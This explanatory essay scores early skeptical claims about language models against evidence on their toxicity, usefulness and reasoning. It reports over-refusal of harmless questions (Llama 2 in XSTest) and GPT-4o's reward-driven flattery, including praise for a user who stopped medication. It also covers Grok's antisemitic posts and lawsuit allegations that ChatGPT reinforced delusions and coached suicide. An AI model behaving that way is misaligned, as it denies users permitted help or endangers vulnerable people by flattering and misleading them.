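OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 has some of the clearest early figures on toxic output. OpenAI prompted its models with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a research collection of web text, and used software to rate what they wrote next. GPT-3.5 produced something toxic 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for content that OpenAI disallows. Both models wrote one token at a time, so generating text that way did not determine how often it was toxic.

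A chatbot can give fewer bad answers by refusing more questions. *XSTest*, which Paul Röttger and colleagues first published in August 2023, checks for excessive refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2, Meta's open model of that summer, refused 38% of them outright when run with Meta's standard instructions. GPT-4 refused about 6%.

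Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety document published with the model) reported that the model gave harmless replies to more than 99% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused well under 1% of harmless requests. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described wrongful refusals as rare. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

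Such cards do not show steady improvement on every measure. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by accepting more compliance with malicious requests, or the reverse, so either rate is hard to interpret alone. On an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

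The classifiers add refusals that tests of the model alone miss. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of wrongful interruptions was probably smaller still, because some of the requests were dangerous. Anthropic reduced the false alarms in Claude Fable 5.1, but that model's *System Card* (2026) says its safeguards would still block some benign uses and were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

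OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's rules. In one, a developer has set up a chatbot that answers only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three, so the right answer is one haiku. A grading model scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and Guo and Wolfe counted a median of 6 or 7 as following the Spec.

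| Model | Share of answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The Spec also covers style and the quality of work, so most of these failures are not rudeness. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Some of the gain is an artefact, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote the current rules. GPT-5 Thinking, the top scorer, was also the grader. The prompts were everyday requests that did not try to trick the model, and even the best model broke a rule in about one test in nine.

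Marcus, who had forecast that GPT-4 would not reliably stay harmless, wrote in *LLMs* (June 2025) that models had failed to follow their instructions from the start and that this was "not getting better". The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic contradict him on everyday requests, but he was writing mostly about agents and people trying to misuse the models, where his case was stronger.

### Flattery and the lapses of 2025

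On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. It congratulated one person who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. Ordinary users in a trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it released the update.

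Critics of human feedback had expected training to cover up bad habits learned from the internet, but here the training itself taught the bad habit. LeCun came closest to describing this failure in a May 2023 talk, where, according to bitdribble, he called language models gullible and said a user could persuade them that 2 + 2 = 5.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery. On a test designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o flattered users in 14.5% of replies and GPT-5 in fewer than 6%.

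Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more crudely on 8 July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. They told the model that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. More than two years earlier, Microsoft had named the same mirroring of tone as a cause of Sydney's behavior.

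Both companies fixed the problem within days by reversing a change, so neither lapse is evidence of a permanent limit. But the lapses show that one careless adjustment can undo years of work on a model's manners while millions of people are using it.

### Delusion, suicide and the state lawsuits

Long, emotional conversations are harder to get right. In August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. That October it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

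Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa also alleges that the chatbot coached people towards suicide (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. The eight states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages (Kanchwala, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

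OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. Those averages are weak evidence about the accusation, which concerns a small number of people who may talk to the chatbot for hours.

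No court had decided the October suits by early December, so their claims are still allegations, and they cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs. But the behavior they describe matches OpenAI's own account of long conversations and the flattery it had found in GPT-4o. Roose had worried about the same behavior in February 2023, when most of the debate was about wrong answers.

### The verdicts on manners

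The claims below get the same verdict on the narrow and the broad reading in each setting.

| Claim | Ordinary conversation | Long emotional conversations | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, February 2023: autoregressive models cannot be non-toxic | Refuted | Partly right | Held so far |
| LeCun, February 2023: they cannot be controllable | Partly right | Partly right | Held so far |
| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023: they cannot balance creativity with constraint | Refuted | Partly right | Held so far |
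| Wolf and colleagues, April 2023: training that only weakens a bad behavior cannot guarantee safety | Not covered | Held so far | Held so far |

For ordinary conversation, the standard is a courteous employee, who seldom insults customers or refuses reasonable requests. GPT-4, a chatbot of the kind LeCun was describing, was already close to that standard in March 2023. Chatbots still flatter users, but flattery is not toxicity. Like Grok's posts, it is evidence against calling chatbots "controllable", because in both cases a company changed its model and the model behaved in ways the company had not intended.

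Hostility like Sydney's has become rare in long conversations, so LeCun's claim about toxicity is only partly right for them. The remaining danger is that a chatbot will agree too readily with someone in distress. The evidence on how often that happens comes mainly from OpenAI and the people suing it.

Determined users can still get forbidden answers from the leading chatbots. Classifiers make this harder but also block some harmless requests, so against hostile users the systems still make both of the mistakes Chomsky and his co-authors described.

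## Whether language models became useful

In his post of 13 February 2023, LeCun also wrote that people should use current language models "as writing aids, not much more". Other critics that winter and spring called chatbots toys, a fad or a nuisance. Error rates alone don't show whether the models were useful, because a model that makes mistakes can still help someone who can easily catch them.

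### Toys, fads and writing aids

LeCun made an exception for code, which he thought language models handled better than general text because the world a program deals with is small, follows fixed rules and is fully observable, unlike the real world. In June he told journalists at a Meta event in Paris that autoregressive models were "not the future". Al-Sibai reported the remark in *Facebook’s Chief AI Scientist Says LLMs Are Just a Passing Fad*, but the phrase "passing fad" was not LeCun's.

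Journalists were blunter. Bogost, whose headline had called ChatGPT a toy, also complained that OpenAI had not explained what it was for, perhaps because the company didn't know either (quoted by New Savanna). On 24 February 2023, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2023) compared the technology to the invention of printing. A writer for The New Republic replied soon afterwards that such programs were "a fun new tool", perhaps handy for the occasional memo, with "no evidence they'll ever amount to much more", and promised to apologise if this proved wrong.

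The writer Cory Doctorow compared AI to cryptocurrency on 9 March, in Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. "Blockchain was a solution in search of a problem," he wrote. "So is AI." He expected small savings, such as BuzzFeed automating its personality quizzes, but thought they would not add up to another internet. Dave Price, the editor of a California newspaper, wondered in *Hype about AI is overblown* (13 May 2023) whether AI was a gimmick that would "fade away in the coming year". He recalled the Segway scooter, which one investor had expected to be bigger than the internet.

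The economist Gary Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk questioned the business case for language models in Salon on 21 February, in an article that Mind Matters also published as *Does New A.I. Live Up to the Hype?* (2023). They doubted that many companies would risk their reputations by letting a model give customers wrong information. Given the cost of running the models, they asked, "where are the big payoffs?"

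Some doubters limited their claims more carefully. In ACOUP's *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux wrote on 17 February 2023 that ChatGPT's effect on teaching was almost entirely negative, but he was judging only the program as it then stood. Business Insider's headline in December 2022 was *Viral chatbot ChatGPT will be overhyped, then overlooked, and then, perhaps, essential*. Brooks expected valuable tools, as long as a person stayed in the loop.

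The claims concern different kinds of usefulness. A model is useful to a person if it helps them finish a task faster or better. It is useful to a firm if the firm changes how it works and earns more as a result, and to an economy if people produce more per hour of work. Gains on tasks may not lead to gains for firms or the economy. For example, an employee who drafts a report in half the time may spend the time saved on unnecessary work. A claim that language models would not be useful can therefore be false for tasks but true for firms or the economy.

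### Writing and customer support

Good evidence about usefulness on individual tasks came within months. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with rewards for good work, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak performers narrowed. Two weeks later, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs.

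These results support LeCun's description of the models as writing aids and count against calling them toys. But the experimenters gave the tasks to strangers, so the tasks couldn't depend much on knowledge of a particular workplace. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *My Thoughts on ChatGPT* in April 2023 that most office writing depends on such knowledge. He gave the example of an email he and some colleagues had written to their dean's office about a confusing point in the university's hiring process, and argued that nothing in ChatGPT's training could have helped them. He concluded that the chatbot was "not useful enough to disrupt most existing jobs". One of his readers asked why an employer couldn't train the model on its own staff's writing.

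A software company had already given its technical support agents an assistant, built on a GPT model and trained on the company's own support chats, that suggested replies during customer conversations. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) could measure its effect in *Generative AI at Work* because the company introduced it gradually, so some agents had it while others did not. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review.

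Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to newer ones. Customers' messages also became more positive, and fewer agents left the company.

Human review addressed Smith and Funk's worry about reputations, because an agent read each suggestion before the customer did. The result is weaker evidence about chatbots that answer customers alone. However, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found in a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that the assistant appeared to disrupt the routines of the best agents.

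### Programmers who were slower than they thought

Early trials in software also found large gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), published in the same month as LeCun's post, reports a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time than those without it.

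Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected that few professional tasks resemble this one, and that the models had probably seen many such servers in training. Their own trial, run by METR, used real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not inflate the results by producing more lines or splitting one job into several. METR calculated

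change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, so a job that took two hours without it took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Forecasts from experts in economics (39% savings) and machine learning (38%) were even further off.

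Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew the code very well, the projects were large, and much of what contributors needed to know was not written down. The last point applies Newport's argument about the dean's office to software. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the Cursor editor, which more than half of them had never used before. The result shows that experts can lose time with AI on projects they know well, but Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models.

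METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

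The later results suggest that AI saved developers time, but both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, estimated an average time saving of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR calls the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and the true time saving was probably larger than the table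 suggests. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence of how much larger, since the first group had also been sure that AI saved them time.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers that separated speed from value. Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their main work and four hours using AI to build data displays that would take 40 hours by hand. They have done 76 hours' worth of work, nearly doubling their speed. But if the displays are worth only as much to the project as six hours of main work, the value of the week has risen by 5%.

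The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. There are reasons to discount both figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The typical respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, which METR considers weak evidence because employers receive much of the benefit.

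### Whole programs in days

Agents let programmers hand over larger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days.

GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

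Rewriting a program suits AI agents unusually well because the old program already does what the new one should. An agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. LeCun's explanation of why models are good at code applies here too. Brooks went further and predicted that by 2030 it would become easier to build software from scratch that closely resembled existing software. The two rewrites support his prediction, but they are little evidence of how well agents decide what to build.

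Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a similar change in ordinary work. It had three AI models estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors completed work estimated at more than 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

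Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. For a typical contribution, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

Progress outside programming was slower. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. A year later Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, granted that coding agents had become impressive but found no equivalent for other kinds of work. In one example, ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

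### Adoption without much profit

More than a billion people used AI by December 2026, so it had not faded. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did over 60% of computing and publishing firms. The share of employees can be much higher than the share of businesses because a large firm counts as only one business, and because employees can use chatbots their employer hasn't adopted.

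Profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of the companies surveyed reported even a small effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the previous figure.

Marcus had made the skeptical case on ChatGPT's third anniversary in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, where he called ChatGPT "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed". He pointed out that productivity studies sometimes found gains of 30% but never the tenfold gains that enthusiasts had promised. He also cited figures suggesting that adoption had stalled. The share of working-age Americans who used generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025.

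Use has grown gradually since the stall, according to the Census figures. His evidence on profits has held up better. He cited an earlier McKinsey study, in which about one company in 20 had integrated AI deeply and credited it with more than 5% of earnings. But the promised tenfold gains were a poor standard for judging whether the technology had failed, because a tool that reliably saved people 30% of their time would be a great success.

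Personal gains don't reach the profit figures partly because speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before. If writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea and a finished product, doubling the speed of coding shortens the whole process by only 15%. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, programmers were producing more code than ever while less of it reached customers. The success rate of automated builds had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

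The same article describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with ideas, but the workers furthest from the field did 13% worse than its experts at carrying them out. A firm that replaces specialists with generalists and a chatbot would probably see a similar gap.

### The economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Much of the money is spent on imports, which limits the effect. Including the accompanying stock market boom, he put the gain at about 0.6%.

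This is mostly the effect of spending on AI, which raises GDP whether or not anyone finds the finished product useful. If the product is useful, output per hour of work should rise. Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

Such a small effect is compatible with the trials. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily get 14% more done, as the support agents did, on a quarter of their work. Total output per hour would then rise by about 0.6% (0.16 × 0.25 × 0.14). US productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the gain would be hard to detect.

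### The verdicts on usefulness

| Claim | Tasks | Firms | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, December 2022: GPT-4 "won't be very useful" for at least a year | Refuted | Held so far | Not covered |
| LeCun, 13 February 2023: writing aids, "not much more" | Partly right | Not covered | Not covered |
| Smith and Funk, 21 February 2023: no big payoffs | Not covered | Partly right | Held so far |
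| The New Republic, early 2023: a fun tool and little more | Refuted | Partly right | Held so far |
| Doctorow, 9 March 2023: a solution in search of a problem | Refuted | Partly right | Held so far |
| Brooks, March 2023: successful uses will have a person in the loop | Held so far | Held so far | Not covered |
| Newport, April 2023: too limited to disrupt most jobs or undermine the economy | Not covered | Held so far | Held so far |
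| Price, 13 May 2023: perhaps a gimmick that fades within a year | Refuted | Refuted | Not covered |

LeCun's claim holds for chatbots of the 2023 kind, which drafted text and code for people to check. He had already noted that they were better at code. As a claim about language models in general, it is wrong, because an agent that moves half a million lines of code to another language does much more than help someone write. By late 2026, models had also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

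The claims that language models were a toy or a solution without a problem were wrong about individual tasks. The main evidence is the customer support study, which counted problems solved in a real workplace. nostalgebraist's forecast for GPT-4 was also wrong about tasks, since workers were already gaining from weaker models, but it came true for firms. Marcus's article cites McKinsey as finding that two-thirds of companies were still only running pilots in late 2025.

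Doctorow, Smith and Funk, and the New Republic's writer are partly right about firms, because over a third of companies report some effect on profit and the rest do not. Their doubts about the economy as a whole have proved right so far, though none of them set a deadline.

Newport's claim was about most jobs, and employees who use AI every day are still a minority. One commenter on his April 2023 post described a company that had just dismissed its four-person marketing department because of ChatGPT. Cases like that show some jobs were vulnerable from the start, which Newport had not denied.

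Brooks's forecast that there would be a person in the loop "in some sense" runs to 2030. Both of the big rewrites had an engineer in charge, though one person supervising 49,000 new lines a day cannot have read them all. The more loosely "in some sense" is interpreted, the harder it is to prove him wrong.

Price only wondered whether AI would fade, so a fair score would treat his forecast as less confident than LeCun's. But his deadline of about May 2024 passed with chatbots still spreading. Business Insider's forecast was wrong in a similar way. ChatGPT may have been overhyped and may yet become essential, but people never overlooked it in between.

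## Claims that language models cannot reason or explain

Doubts about language models' accuracy, manners and usefulness often rested on a broader claim that a program trained to predict words cannot reason. If that were true, a model could not notice when one sentence of its answer contradicted another. It could be polite only in situations that resembled its training, and nobody could trust it with work in which each step depends on the one before. The faults of 2023 models would also share a cause that neither human feedback nor a search engine could remove.

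Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made the fullest case that language models cannot reason or explain in their New York Times essay of 8 March 2023. Later that month, Brooks wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason". In August, *GPT-4 Can’t Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 problems. Arkoudas called its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive but remained highly skeptical that it could reason. He was judging only GPT-4, so the achievements of later models are not evidence against his claim.

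For scoring these claims, "reason" means to reach a correct conclusion by valid steps on a problem whose solution was not in the training text.

### The falling apple

Chomsky and colleagues used a falling apple to distinguish explanation from description and prediction. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that gravity is the cause, and that the apple would not have fallen without it. They argued that machine learning stops at prediction, and that the "deepest flaw" of programs like ChatGPT was their inability to say what is not the case and what could not be the case.

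They drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists look for powerful theories rather than probable ones. Aristotle thought that apples fall because the earth is their natural place, which only raises the question of why it is. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time seems far less likely, but it explains why they fall. They argued that a program that picks the most probable answer would never arrive at Einstein's theory.

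The essay ended with an exchange in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars for human life. The chatbot summarised both sides and replied that it had no personal perspective, which he and his co-authors blamed on a "moral indifference born of unintelligence". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, disagreed in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He wrote that OpenAI had trained the chatbot not to take sides because a consumer product that did so would attract more complaints. Aaronson's explanation is more likely, so the exchange is poor evidence about whether ChatGPT can reason.

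Most of this is philosophy, but the essay also made claims that people could check, about a sentence and about invented languages.

### A sentence about John

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". The sentence means that other people can't talk to John, whereas in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who would do the talking. Someone who went by surface resemblance might miss this change. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means that he ate something or other, so "John is too stubborn to talk to" might seem to mean that he won't talk to someone or other.

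The essay did not report a test, but its readers soon ran one. In *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, a user posted ChatGPT's answer 37 minutes after the discussion began. The answer was that John is unwilling to listen to others and that his stubbornness makes it hard to communicate with him. Aaronson also tried the sentence and found that ChatGPT seemed to interpret it correctly.

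One example is weak evidence, especially when linguists had discussed it for decades and it was probably in the training data. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested new sentences of a related kind. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Picking the nearest name therefore gives the right answer for "told" but not for "promised". Qwen3-14B, an open model, chose the right paraphrase for 23 of 24 "told" sentences and 14 of 24 "promised" sentences, where guessing would get about 12. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified the right person every time, so the model had represented the answer even when it chose the wrong paraphrase.

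The mistake that Chomsky and his co-authors described is therefore real in small models. Stronger models do better, and can do better than people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. For example, they read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and were asked whether the man hunted the deer. The sentence doesn't say that he did, but only 13% of people answered no. Another example was "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that people can ignore any head injury. People got 28% of such sentences right and GPT-5 got 83%.

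Across all seven kinds, people averaged 28.3%, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% at low effort and 88.9% at high effort. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage because they saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* argues that earlier comparisons instead overestimated people and underestimated models.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) rests on the premise that programs like ChatGPT cannot explain syntax, which was close to the truth at the time. The essay discusses ChatGPT's attempts to imitate Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. ChatGPT repeated an explanation of the sentence's point but could not apply it, and offered "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly", which makes sense.

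In *Large linguistic models* (2023, later revised to include newer models), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested this ability on sentences they had written. One was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted either a plaster cast out or a woman expelled. All four models recognised the ambiguity. When asked to draw the sentence's two grammatical structures, GPT-4 produced diagrams too confused to interpret, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, drew both correctly apart from a few unusual labels. On 120 problems in syntax and phonology (the study of sound patterns), graded by three linguistics students, o1 did far better than the other models but was still often wrong.

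*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, reported failures by a later model, o3-mini-high, on basic rules of phrase structure. The results show that explanations of syntax were still unreliable in early 2025, but the essay had ruled out the ability altogether.

### Languages that no child could learn

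Chomsky has long argued that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn and so lets them learn quickly from little speech. A rule such as "put the plural ending four words after the verb" would fall outside those limits, because the rules of human languages depend on phrases, not on counting words. The essay claimed that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". It linked to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had tested an older kind of neural network.

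Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They trained it from scratch five times on ordinary English and five times on each altered version of the same text. They used perplexity to measure how well the model had learned each version. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

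GPT-2 learned English best. It did worst on sentences in random order, and next worst on sentences scrambled by a fixed pattern for each sentence length. Reversed sentences and displaced verb endings were only slightly harder than English. Kallini and her colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim, but noted that they had tried only one kind of model and one base language.

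Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. A random order has no pattern to learn, and a different fixed scramble for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They thought the informative cases were the ones GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, since a child supposedly could not learn them at all. Tim Hunter made a different objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024). A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit, such as a noun phrase. In the English-like version, the ending came straight after the verb, and a model can learn that without recognising any phrases.

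Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages and six alterations of each. GPT-2 found the real language easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Their tokenization and training settings differed from those of Kallini and colleagues, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Larger models narrow the gap. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on altered English than on ordinary English:

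| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | +83.9% | +33.6% | +39.3% |
| Fixed scramble for each sentence length | +58.3% | +21.8% | +17.0% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | +30.3% | +13.3% | +10.1% |
| Reversed from a random point onwards | +9.9% | +5.5% | +2.9% |
| Verb ending moved four words along | +32.9% | +2.2% | +1.2% |

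The last two alterations barely reduced the largest model's performance, which is close to "equal facility". But the larger models had been trained on English before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text. They may have learned a way to disguise English, as an English-speaking child learns Pig Latin, rather than a new language.

The essay was therefore wrong about random order and nearly right about several languages that follow an unnatural rule. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose using the mismatches to find out what makes models learn more like people, for example by weakening the models' near-perfect memory for earlier words.

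None of this limits what language models can do, since being able to learn more languages than a child can doesn't make a model worse at English. The experiments bear on whether language models are good theories of human learning, which mattered a great deal to Chomsky but matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

### What predicting the next word requires

People who doubted that chatbots could reason often made no argument beyond saying that the programs only predict the next word. One MetaFilter commenter wrote that chatbots understand no more than a meat grinder understands hamburger. The next-word argument assumes that counting which words go together is enough for prediction. Often it is, but the token that follows "17 × 24 =" is 408, and a model whose training data lacked that problem can reliably predict the answer only by working it out. Training a model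 to predict the next word therefore doesn't determine how it makes the prediction.

Kallini and her colleagues examined one case of how GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. They gave the model a sentence with a singular subject, then replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject. The model then predicted a plural verb ending. Training on prediction alone had produced an internal record of whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model used that record several words later.

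Training a model to predict text does not guarantee that it learns mechanisms for reasoning. If a shortcut is usually right, such as picking the nearest name, the model may learn that instead. Reasoning models are trained on more than prediction, and they write out their working, so they can use the result of one step in the next.

### Two old problems in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated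 reasoning* (May 2026).

The model reached a conclusion that Erdős had thought false and supported it with an argument that experts could check. A program that gave the most probable answer in the literature would have agreed with Erdős. The model's result is hard to reconcile with the description of such systems as "extrapolating the most likely conversational response".

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came out in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis had become the best-known open problem in mathematics. Computers had checked trillions of these inputs without finding one off the line, but checking could not prove that none existed.

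The proof establishes that a zero off the line could not exist, which is a statement of "what could not be the case". In their essay, Chomsky and his co-authors had called the ability to make such statements the most critical of any intelligence. They might fairly answer that a mathematical proof is not a causal explanation of why apples fall, but they had not limited the missing ability to physics.

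### Uneven ability

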